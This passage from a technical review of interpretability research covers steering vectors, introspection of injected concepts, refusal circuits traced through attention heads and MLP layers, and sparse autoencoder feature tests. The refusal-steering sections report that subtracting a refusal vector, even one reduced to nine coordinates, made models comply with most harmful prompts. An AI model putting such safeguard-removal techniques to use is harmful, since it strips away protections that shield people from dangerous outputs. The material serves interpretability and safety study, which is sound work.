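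Macar and colleagues also analysed a vector they had trained to help the model report injections. Adding it at layer 29 alongside the concept vectors raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts outside its training data. The features most closely aligned with it respond to function words and punctuation, which give no hint of its purpose, but the logit lens showed "YES" in the layers shortly after layer 29. With this vector in place, the gates mattered less and more of the effect passed through layers 58 to 61.

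The features that make up most of the trained vector are different from those through which it changes the answer, so it is useful to trace a vector as well as decompose it. But tracing needs a specific output to explain. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between two scores is an obvious choice. For a vector that makes a whole response more flattering, a researcher would first have to find a number that measures flattery.

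### Why naming the concept is different

To report an injection, the model must detect that something in its activations doesn't fit the prompt. It can name the injected concept without detecting this. For example, a vector for bread raises the score of the word "bread" if it reaches the last layers mostly intact.

Macar and colleagues measured naming separately from detection by starting the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and letting it fill in the topic. Detection was most frequent when they added the vector in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late ones. This makes sense if detection depends on carriers and gates, because a vector added near the end leaves them few layers in which to respond, although a word can still be read from a late layer.

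Patching also affected detection and naming differently. Setting the gates back to their unsteered values reduced detection by about three quarters but lowered naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model still had access to the concept even when it would usually have reported not noticing it.

Resetting the evidence carriers affected naming more, lowering it to 38.3%. Some of these carriers respond to the concept itself, so they probably help with both tasks. The two mechanisms therefore overlap in the layers soon after the injection and differ more in later layers.

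A vector can also influence what the model writes even when the gates keep the model from reporting anything. In 100 trials with the vector for mirrors, the model never reported an injected thought, but in one of its denials it discussed "the inherent limitations of self-perception".

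## Which attention heads read an added vector, and what do they take from it?

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, replacing the outputs of whole attention layers hardly changed how often Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought. Refusal steering depends much more on attention. Cheng and colleagues traced refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and found that the vectors act largely through what the heads copy and little through changes in where the heads attend.

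Steering had a strong effect on refusal. Without it, the models answered at least 99% of the harmless test prompts and complied with at most 4% of the harmful ones. Adding the mean-difference vector made them refuse at least 97% of the harmless prompts, and subtracting it made them comply with 80 to 85% of the harmful ones.

### Comparing two runs token by token

Steering changes a whole response, not just one word, so Cheng and colleagues first generated a response with the steered model. They then ran the model on the prompt and this response, with and without the vector, and recorded which next token each run ranked highest at every token of the response.

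For example, a steered response might begin with "I cannot" where the unsteered model would have begun with "Sure". The researchers first compare "I" with "Sure". They then give both runs "I" as the text so far and compare their predictions for the next token. They skip every position where the runs agree, because steering has no effect there to explain. In Gemma, the runs disagreed at about 40,000 of 154,000 positions. At the rest, the text so far was enough to make both runs prefer the same token.

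At each remaining position, let $m$ be the score of the token ranked highest in the steered run minus the score of the token ranked highest in the unsteered run. The goal is to find which connections inside the model raise $m$. A connection carries the output of one part $u$ to the input of a later part $w$. An attention head has three inputs: the queries and keys, which its QK circuit compares, and the values, which its OV circuit copies.

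Testing up to 195,865 connections one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimate the importance of each from gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to w) = \big(u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}\big)^{\top}\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}\right|_{\alpha_t}.$$

The term in brackets is how much steering changed the output of $u$. The gradient measures how strongly $m$ depends on the input of $w$. They average the gradient over ten steering strengths $\alpha_t$ between zero and full strength, much as steering attribution does. They then average the scores over all positions and responses, including those the unsteered model wrote.

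The connections with the highest scores form a circuit, after the researchers remove any that don't lie on a path from the steering layer to the output. To test a circuit $C$, they steer the model but let every connection outside $C$ carry its unsteered value. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(\emptyset)$ comes from the unsteered model and $m(M)$ from the fully steered one. If $m$ is −3 without steering, 5 with full steering and 3.8 when only the circuit carries the effect, the faithfulness is 6.8 / 8 = 0.85.

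The researchers also used that value as their threshold for a successful circuit. The circuits reached it with about 900 of Gemma's 8,790 connections, 13,500 of Llama's 124,441 and 16,100 of Qwen's 195,865, or 8 to 11% of each model's total. The remaining connections on their own had a faithfulness near zero. The test is somewhat lenient, because the researchers built and tested the circuits on the same prompts. But circuits built from only one kind of response, such as steered answers to harmful prompts, also largely passed, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the result.

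A list of 13,500 connections explains little by itself. It is more informative to see where the most important ones end:

| Destination | Gemma (top 100) | Llama (top 1,000) | Qwen (top 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 50% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Values | 16% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| Queries | 0% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Keys | 0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Final token scores | 34% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

Connections into queries make up 46 to 65% of all connections, so we would expect many of them near the top of the ranking by chance. They instead appear further down, and make up more than a third of the full circuits in Llama and Qwen.

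### The steering value vector

To find out what a head copies from a steering vector, Cheng and colleagues separate the vector's contribution from everything else the head copies. The equation for a head in the first section left out one step. Before an attention layer reads the stream, the model divides the vector at each position by its root mean square $r$ and multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight. If $\gamma$ holds these weights and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, the head's input at position $j$ after steering is

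$$\frac{\gamma \odot (h_j + \alpha v)}{r_j} = \frac{\gamma \odot h_j}{r_j} + \frac{\alpha\,(\gamma \odot v)}{r_j}.$$

The head multiplies this by $W_{OV}$ and sums over positions with its attention weights $a_{ij}$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{r_j}\, W_{OV}(\gamma \odot h_j) \;+\; \alpha\Big(\sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{r_j}\Big)\, W_{OV}(\gamma \odot v).$$

The steering value vector is $W_{OV}(\gamma \odot v)$. In the paper, vectors are rows and the steering vector is $s$, so the formula there is $(s \odot \gamma)W_{OV}$. The prompt affects how much of this vector the head writes, through the sum in brackets, but not its direction. Gemma normalises again after the attention layer, multiplying the coordinates by a second set of weights.

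In the running example, $v = (4, 2)$ has four parts anger and two parts exclamation marks. Suppose both weights in $\gamma$ are 1 and a head's $W_{OV}$ maps the anger coordinate to zero and triples the exclamation mark coordinate. Its steering value vector is then $(0, 6)$, so this head reads only the exclamation marks, although most of the vector is anger.

The equation also suggests why attention patterns might matter little. The steering vector is present at every position and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1, so if $r_j$ has the same value $r$ at every position, the head writes exactly $\alpha/r$ times the steering value vector, whether it attends to one token or a hundred. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) earlier derived a simpler version that ignores the normalisation.

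Steering at every position also limits how far the patterns can shift. Leaving aside the normalisation and the way models encode token positions, the comparison between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$(h_i + \alpha v)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(h_j + \alpha v) = h_i^{\top} W_{QK}h_j + \alpha\, v^{\top} W_{QK}h_j + \alpha\, h_i^{\top} W_{QK}v + \alpha^2\, v^{\top} W_{QK}v.$$

The last two terms are the same for every $j$, and adding the same constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, so only $\alpha\, v^{\top} W_{QK}h_j$ can move attention from one token to another. This term could still be large, so the algebra makes stable attention patterns plausible but doesn't prove that they occur.

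### Reading words from the heads

A steering value vector is a direction in the residual stream, so the logit lens can show which output words it favours. The unknown positive number in front doesn't change the ranking of the words. The table gives one important head for each model, with words that Cheng and colleagues found among the top 20:

| Model and vector | Words from the vector itself | Words from one head |
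|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained vector | "disambiguazione", "httphttps" | "prohibition", "forbidding", "safety" (layer 16, head 1) |
| Llama, mean difference | "istan", "nowhere", "sympath" | "forbidden", "prohibited", "cannot" (layer 15, head 15) |
| Qwen, mean difference | "illegal", "unethical", "lawful" | "forbidden", "prohibited", "illegal" (layer 22, head 4) |

In Gemma and Llama, the heads produce clear words even though the vector does not. A vector added halfway through the model may come close to output words only after a head's OV circuit transforms it.

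The match varies between heads. The Llama list above is full of words for prohibition, but the list for head 7 of Gemma's layer 17 mixes "never" and "malignant" with "ciudad" and fragments of several languages. The researchers picked the words for their figures by hand, though they also print the full lists. With 20 words per head and many heads to choose from, a few words will look relevant by chance. Making the same lists for unrelated vectors would show how many to expect.

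Some heads counteract the steering. Head 6 in Gemma's layer 17 has a strongly negative importance score, and the top words for its steering value vector make no sense. When the researchers reversed that vector's sign, words related to harm appeared, so this head removes those concepts when the steering vector is present. In Qwen's layer 22, head 4 writes towards "forbidden" and "illegal", and reversing the sign for head 6 gives almost the same words, so head 6 removes roughly what head 4 adds.

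Cheng and colleagues think superposition may be the cause. A direction that represents a concept well for some heads may be reversed in others, because the heads' matrices have to share the same crowded space.

### Freezing patterns and values

The scores and word lists suggest that values matter more than attention patterns. To test this, Cheng and colleagues disabled one route at a time while the models wrote full responses with the mean-difference vector added.

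To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far and saved every head's attention weights. They then ran the steered model on the same text with those weights, took its next token, and repeated the procedure. They froze the values in the same way. In a third test, they removed only the steering value vectors by subtracting the normalised steering vector from the input to each head's values. In a fourth, they subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to the MLP layers.

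The table shows how much each intervention reduced steering success, in percentage points. "Up" means adding the vector to make the model refuse harmless prompts, and "down" means subtracting it on harmful ones.

| Intervention | Gemma up / down | Llama up / down | Qwen up / down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns frozen | 3 / 6 | 11 / 15 | 5 / 13 | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 57 / 74 | 96 / 60 | 47 / 50 | 64.00 |
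| Steering value vectors removed | 35 / 60 | 86 / 38 | 17 / 46 | 47.00 |
| Direct MLP input removed | 29 / 23 | 50 / 76 | 60 / 33 | 45.17 |

Freezing the patterns caused the smallest loss in every column, though the loss still reached 15 points for Llama. The saved weights also come from text that the steered model wrote. Once a response begins with a refusal, even unsteered heads will attend to the refusing words, so steering can still affect attention through the text. This influence can't explain the whole effect, because it was equally present when the researchers froze the values, and steering mostly failed then.

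Removing the steering value vectors caused a 47-point drop, almost three quarters of the drop from freezing all values. The rest comes from indirect changes, where earlier heads and MLP layers respond to the vector and alter the residual stream, and later heads copy those alterations too. In Qwen, increasing refusal depended mostly on indirect changes. Removing the steering value vectors caused a 17-point drop, compared with 47 points from freezing all values.

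The percentages can't be added up as shares of a total, because an MLP layer that no longer receives the vector directly still receives the heads' output, and removing either input can break a step that needs both. The figures do show that heads are only part of the explanation. About half of the most important connections lead to MLP layers, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look closely at what those layers compute.

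### Different vectors in the same circuit

For Gemma and Llama, the researchers also trained two refusal vectors directly, at the same layer as the mean-difference vector. They optimised one to make desired responses likely, and the other to make them more likely than undesired ones. All three vectors steered about equally well, but the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

The vectors' circuits were much more alike than their directions. For any two vectors, at least about 90% of the connections in the smaller circuit were also in the larger one. Cheng and colleagues then steered with one vector while letting only another vector's circuit carry the effect. Each circuit recovered most of the effect of each vector. A random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10%.

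This helps explain how vectors with different contents can change behaviour in the same way. Their effect depends on the part of each vector that the attention heads read, which may be a small part of its length. A researcher who decomposed the three vectors into features could get three different lists and wrongly conclude that the vectors work by three different mechanisms.

Vectors that share connections can still pass different information through them. Head 1 in Gemma's layer 16 gave words for "forbidden" with all three vectors, but head 6 in layer 25 gave harm-related words for only two. For the third, none appeared in the top 100.

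The comparison with random circuits is also a weak test. Any vector that makes a model refuse has to raise the scores of similar opening words, so the circuits would probably overlap in the last few layers anyway. A harder comparison would use a vector for another behaviour, such as flattery. If its circuit were almost as interchangeable, the shared connections would be general-purpose rather than specific to refusal. The three vectors also weren't fully independent, since some of the training responses for the learned vectors came from a model steered with the mean-difference vector.

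### How many coordinates matter

If the model parts that read a vector use only part of it, the vector should still work without the rest. Cheng and colleagues calculated how strongly $m$ depends on each coordinate of the vector, again averaging the gradient over several strengths. They then set the coordinates with low gradients to zero and steered with the remaining ones. Most of the effect remained until they had removed about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

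Cruder methods also worked surprisingly well, even after dropping up to about 80% of the coordinates, smallest first, or up to about 40% at random. The refusal signal is therefore spread over many coordinates that can replace one another, and choosing them by gradient matters mainly when few are kept.

In an extreme case, the researchers kept only nine of the 3,072 coordinates in Llama's vector. Subtracting this reduced vector suppressed refusal almost as well as subtracting the full one, with a success rate of 82.7% on a new set of harmful prompts, compared with 87.2% for the full vector. Adding it barely increased refusal. The model still answered 95.5% of harmless prompts, so the nine coordinates don't account for everything the full vector does.

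Removing coordinates also did not reduce the damage the vectors did to the model's predictions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 12.8 for unsteered Gemma, 17.6 with the full mean-difference vector, and 20.1 with 84% of that vector's coordinates removed. The removed coordinates seem to have offset some of the damage that the others do.

The coordinates that remained in the three vectors overlapped more than expected by chance. This is further evidence that the same model parts read all three, but it doesn't give a readable description of the vectors, because a vector with few coordinates can still mix many features.

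### Vectors trained for reasoning

Refusal could be a special case, since the first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal. Sinii and colleagues studied vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained these vectors with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In each run they trained a single vector at one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged.

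Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six sets of mathematics problems before training. Training the whole model raised this to 43.8%, while adding a vector after the last layer instead raised it to 29.4%. No attention heads or MLP layers come after that point, so the vector can only change the scores of output words, and it raised the score of "To" the most. Just starting the answer with "To" raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector had a weaker effect and mostly raised the score of "Step".

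A vector added one layer earlier reached 36.9% in Qwen. Only one layer can read it, so Sinii and colleagues could test that layer's parts separately. When they added the vector after the layer's attention heads, so that only the MLP layer and the output received it, more than half of the gain remained. They then also gave the vector to the queries, keys or values of one head at a time. Giving it to the queries, the keys or most heads' values made little difference, but giving it to one head's values restored the full gain.

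The earlier equation explains what this head contributes. The head adds nearly the same vector at every position, regardless of where it attends, which amounts to shifting the input of the MLP layer. A vector trained for the point between attention and the MLP layer worked just as well, reaching 38.8%. In Llama, skipping the heads preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head supplied the rest, so several heads may contribute together.

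As with refusal, the vectors worked through values and MLP layers, and there was little sign that attention patterns mattered. The heads were less important than in refusal steering, but these vectors had at most one layer of heads left to pass through, while the refusal vectors had many.

Sinii and colleagues also compared vectors from different layers of Qwen. As a vector's effect travelled through the model, it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. Yet for vectors from every layer except the last, the average changes at the output had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. So vectors at different layers can also have similar effects on the output without resembling each other. This has limits, because when the researchers trained further vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original, each one did worse than the one before.

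### Reporting where a vector is

In all these experiments, the researchers added the vector at every token position. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added one at a single position and asked the model to say where. If only position $p$ carries the vector, its direct contribution to a head's output becomes

$$\alpha\,\frac{a_{ip}}{r_p}\, W_{OV}(\gamma \odot v),$$

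which is proportional to the attention that the head pays to $p$. The key at $p$ also changes while the other keys stay the same, so a head can single out that position.

The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the model has to answer with a label or "none". The researchers added concept vectors at one of the first few layers and looked only at the scores for the first token of the answer. They tested Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on concepts that had done well in a preliminary test, so the rates below are higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts. Random directions of the same length hardly ever led to a correct position.

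Zou and colleagues found two groups of heads. Gate heads, in the middle layers, influence whether the model names any position at all. To find them, the researchers searched for the 32 heads that changed the answer most when their outputs were swapped together between runs with and without a vector. These heads are unrelated to the gate features found with transcoders, which belong to MLP layers. Router heads influence which position the model names. Each model has only one or two, in a single later layer.

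| Result | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector present: correct position | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| No vector: correct "none" | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Vector present: wrong "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| The same, with gate heads reset to their values without a vector | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Router heads redirected: model names the new position | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
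| Router heads redirected: model names the true position | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |

The last two rows come from the most direct test of attention patterns. When a vector is present, the router heads attend more to the token just after the affected word. The researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word instead, without changing anything else. Qwen and Llama then usually named that other word, incorrectly. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which still named the true position in more than a quarter of cases.

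Another experiment took the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with the vector at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of cases and the position from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5%. But the router heads were not enough on their own, since the models mostly answered "none" when the gate heads were reset, even if the router heads' outputs came from a run with a vector.

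Inside the gate heads, changes in values matter more than changes in attention weights, which is closer to what Cheng and colleagues found. For concepts that Gemma located well, removing the changes in the gate heads' attention weights lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 74.1%, while removing the changes in their values lowered it to 13.9%. Qwen showed a similar contrast, and in Llama both effects were smaller. So even in this task, attention weights are decisive mainly for the one or two heads that pick out a position.

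Zou and colleagues also asked why the models locate some concepts better than others. Well-located concepts changed the gate heads' keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as poorly located ones, but the heads' queries picked up those changes 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. How well the models locate a concept therefore seems to depend more on how well the heads can read its vector than on how much the vector changes their keys.

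### Heads or transcoder features

Zou and colleagues criticise the transcoder-based tracing in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* because a transcoder is trained separately from the model, so its features may not correspond to anything the model computes. They also object to using a language model to grade free-form answers, which adds another source of error. Their method needs neither a transcoder nor a grader, because it works with the model's attention heads and a fixed set of answers.

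The objection applies most to the finer description of the MLP layer, in which thousands of features each have a name and a contribution, because a different transcoder might divide the same layer differently. It applies less to two of the other earlier findings. The researchers identified the most important MLP layer by replacing its real output, which requires no transcoder. They also changed the gate features inside the real model, and its answers changed.

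A search restricted to attention heads can't find an MLP layer that matters, and Zou and colleagues leave the MLP layers for future work. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examined the 50 heads that seemed most likely to matter and found that none of their outputs made it easier to tell detected concepts from undetected ones.

The two results are compatible because the tasks require different things. A model asked whether there is an injected thought needs to detect that something is unusual, while a model asked to name one of ten positions has to move information from the affected word to the end of the prompt, which only attention heads can do. The vectors were also added at different depths, at layer 37 of 62 in the yes-or-no task and within the first four layers in the other.

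The same distinction affects how far the refusal results extend to other kinds of steering. Kharlapenko and colleagues, for instance, added their task-detection features only at the "Y" in "X → Y", so heads could carry the effect forward only by attending to "Y" or to a token that had already received information from it. Freezing the heads' attention patterns could therefore weaken the effect much more than it did in refusal steering.

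## How can one tell whether a list of features explains a vector's effect?

Decomposing a steering vector gives a list of features, and tracing it gives a list of model parts that respond to it. Neither list shows that the named features cause the change in behaviour. Four tests bear on this, roughly in rising order of strength:

1. The features add up to nearly the whole vector.
2. Steering with their sum changes behaviour as much as steering with the vector does.
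3. The effect disappears when a researcher removes these features from the vector.
4. The heads and MLP layers that carry the effect respond to these features, and not to the rest of the vector.

### What each test can miss

The first test measures only length. Suppose a vector $v = (10, 1)$ has 10 units of formality and 1 of refusal, and the dictionary has a feature for formality but none for refusal. A later layer raises the score of "I cannot" by 5 for every unit of refusal and ignores formality.

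| Vector added | Share of squared length | Change in the score of "I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector, (10, 1) | 100% | 5 |
| The listed feature, (10, 0) | 99% | 0 |
| The residual, (0, 1) | 1% | 5 |

The list passes the first test almost perfectly and fails the other three. Someone who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the vector causes refusals by making the model formal. Steering with the residual alone, as in the last row, is an easy way to catch this mistake.

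Passing the second test shows that the features are enough to produce the behaviour, but the original vector may produce it in another way. The anger feature that steered better than its source vector passed this test, and task vector cleaning passes it almost by design. The steering method also matters. A common method raises a feature's activation inside the autoencoder and replaces the model's activation with the decoded result. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this method because it could add reconstruction error to the activation. Adding the sum of features directly to the model's own activation keeps that error out of the comparison.

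The second and third tests can give different results. Suppose a model refuses once a later layer's input rises by 3. If the listed features and the rest of the vector each raise it by 4, the list passes the second test because it is enough to cause refusals, but fails the third because refusals continue without it. If each part raises the input by only 2, the list fails the second test but passes the third, because the model refuses only when both parts are present.

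Removing a feature can also take away more than its name suggests. Projecting the shouting feature out of the earlier anger vector leaves only 0.48 of its four parts anger. Shouting would then look essential to the vector, even though the vector was made without it.

A feature can have the right direction and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested autoencoder features that closely matched known features. In an excellent autoencoder, 9% of them had no causal effect, and in a degraded one up to 77% had none, including some whose cosine similarity to their match was about 1.000.

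The fourth test connects the list to the model parts that read the vector. A head's OV circuit is linear, so if $r$ is the residual of the decomposition, the steering value vector splits into one term per feature and one for the residual:

$$W_{OV}(\gamma \odot v) = \sum_i c_i\, W_{OV}(\gamma \odot d_i) + W_{OV}(\gamma \odot r).$$

If most of an important head's output comes from the last term, the list does not explain that output. An MLP layer is not linear, so a researcher has to subtract one feature's contribution from the layer's input and measure how the output changes.

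A later layer can contain information about a listed feature without using it, so finding that information there doesn't show that the feature helps explain the vector's effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, describes a proof that suitable random one-layer MLPs make every pairwise combination of their input features readable, even though they haven't been trained to use any of them. A list that matches what the later parts of the model read may also not be the only one that does, since dissimilar refusal vectors can work through largely the same circuit.

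### Structure in the reconstruction error

The example with the small residual matters because reconstruction error is far from random noise, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted a linear map that predicts an autoencoder's error from the activation it reconstructs. Across the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 autoencoders they tested, the map explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error. A similar map explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

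This has a direct consequence for steering vectors. If $B$ is the fitted map, $b$ a constant and $n(x)$ the part of the error that the map can't predict, then

$$\varepsilon(x) = Bx + b + n(x), \qquad \Delta\varepsilon = Bv + \Delta n.$$

The second equation gives the error that remains when a researcher encodes the prompts separately and subtracts the results. Averaging over more prompts may shrink $\Delta n$, but it does not change $Bv$, which depends only on the steering vector. The list can therefore miss part of the vector no matter how many prompts are used.

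The part of the vector that the features miss can affect the model. Engels and colleagues put the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error into the model separately, and each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also cite follow-up work on why reconstruction errors disturb a model more than random noise does. This gap disappears if the noise points along the difference between two real activations. Steering vectors are made from such differences, so the error in reconstructing one may well lie in directions the model responds to.

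A better search for features helps only a little. Gradient pursuit raised the share of variance explained but barely reduced the unpredictable error. Larger autoencoders also performed poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Specialised training data seems to help more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and found that their errors were smaller than Gemma Scope's and harder to predict with a linear map. Gemma Scope's errors still contained linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have represented. A large residual may therefore mean that a general dictionary lacks features for the vector's subject, and a dictionary trained on text closer to that subject could recover some of them.

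### Two dictionaries, two lists

Even a residual of zero leaves room for disagreement. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie along one direction, infinitely many autoencoders can reconstruct them perfectly, and two of them can do so with features that are almost perpendicular to each other's. A small case shows how. Let $v$, $u$ and $u'$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. One dictionary contains

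$$d_+ = 0.1\,v + 0.995\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.1\,v - 0.995\,u,$$

and the other contains the same pair with $u'$ in place of $u$. In both, five units of each feature add up to exactly $v$, because the sideways parts cancel. But the cosine between any feature of one dictionary and any feature of the other is only 0.01, so the two lists would probably have unrelated names.

This case is also a problem for the third test. Removing $d_-$ from the sum leaves $0.5\,v + 4.97\,u$. This halves the intended component along $v$ and introduces a perpendicular component along $u$ that is about ten times as large as what remains of it. The model's behaviour would probably change a great deal, mainly because of the $u$ component.

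Trained dictionaries differ less than this. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which reported the earlier figure of 30% shared features for Llama 3 8B, found that 42% were shared in a smaller dictionary for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had convincing descriptions, so a convincing description does not guarantee that another training run would find the same feature.

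In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested which features reappear by training 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if any feature in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Agreement is higher than in Llama, but the dictionary is eight times smaller and the matching rule is looser.

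The unstable features mattered less to the model. They are active less often, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them as stable ones. Switching off the unstable ones still affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Unstable features also responded more often to word fragments and punctuation. Longer training reduced their share only to about 8%.

The unstable features from different runs largely occupy the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space, but the runs apparently divide that region into different directions. If two dictionaries differ on three features in a steering vector, the sum of the three may still match. A researcher could compare the combined contributions of such groups before concluding that one of the lists is wrong.

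### Random dictionaries as a control

Most of these tests need a comparison with features that nobody expects to mean anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide several in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

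They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at random values. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In a softer version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. This version came close to ordinary autoencoders on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), on how well a language model's descriptions predict when features are active (0.87 against 0.90), and on editing facts such as which country a city is in (0.73 against 0.72).

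The softer version, however, still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned feature, while two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions were kept fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. These results show that good scores are weak evidence for particular features, not that training adds nothing.

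Feature descriptions are an especially weak check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the feature descriptions scored about as well as those from trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues also saw high description scores in a random GPT-2, but hardly any of its features reappeared from one run to the next. Comparing the features with those in a second dictionary can therefore reveal a problem that reading their descriptions would not.

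Steering can be tested with similar controls. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 dictionaries on a model of astronomical images and steered with directions of equal length. All 15 beat a random direction, but on average they did worse than a mean-difference vector. The paper describes testing a single dictionary as uninformative because results varied so much between random seeds. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would steer well.

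### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of autoencoder features with mean-difference vectors. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts were the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, which should have favoured the autoencoders. Each mean-difference vector came from 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, which a language model helped to produce. The autoencoder method used the direction of the feature with the matching description.

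For each concept, the steered model answered ten general instructions at 14 different strengths. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency, and how well it followed the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on half the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

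Averaged over the four layers, mean-difference vectors scored 0.239 and single features 0.165. The two were closer on individual concepts, where mean-difference vectors won 58.7% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Both did far worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894. ReFT-r1, a vector trained to both detect and produce the concept, scored 0.543.

Wu and colleagues also used the training examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. As with the neuroticism features described earlier, a feature that tracks a concept does not necessarily produce it, so a list of features chosen by their activations can include some that do not produce the concept.

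AxBench tests whether one named feature can replace a vector, not whether several features together explain it. A low score could mean the concept needs more than one feature, or the feature's description was wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, since the automatic descriptions often concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

### Choosing features by what they do

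Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular text, from output features, which make the model produce it. One input feature, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary". Steering with it did nothing at moderate strengths and produced strings of "school" at high ones. A layer 22 feature for hair was an output feature but not an input feature, and steering with it gave a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Input features are most common in early layers and output features in late ones, and few features are both.

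To find output features, they use the logit lens to list the 20 words that a feature's direction favours. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and take the best-ranked of those words. If its rank is $r$, its probability $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p.$$

The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without it. The table gives AxBench steering scores for Gemma 2 9B before and after discarding features with output scores below 0.1.

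| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean-difference vectors (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Single features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Single features, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Single features, filtered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered features beat the mean-difference vectors at both layers, but part of the improvement did not come from filtering. At layer 31, repeating the experiment without a filter raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the increase. They did not rerun the mean-difference vectors, whose scores might also have risen. The filter also drops concepts whose features fail it, so the last row averages over fewer and probably easier concepts than the rows above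 it.

Later results are mixed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how they change the model's confidence in its output tokens. This raised the average AxBench steering score from 0.171 to 0.399 for autoencoders on Qwen 2.5 3B. The relative gains were smaller on Gemma 2 9B. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review, still rates steering with autoencoders as less effective than simpler methods, based mainly on AxBench.

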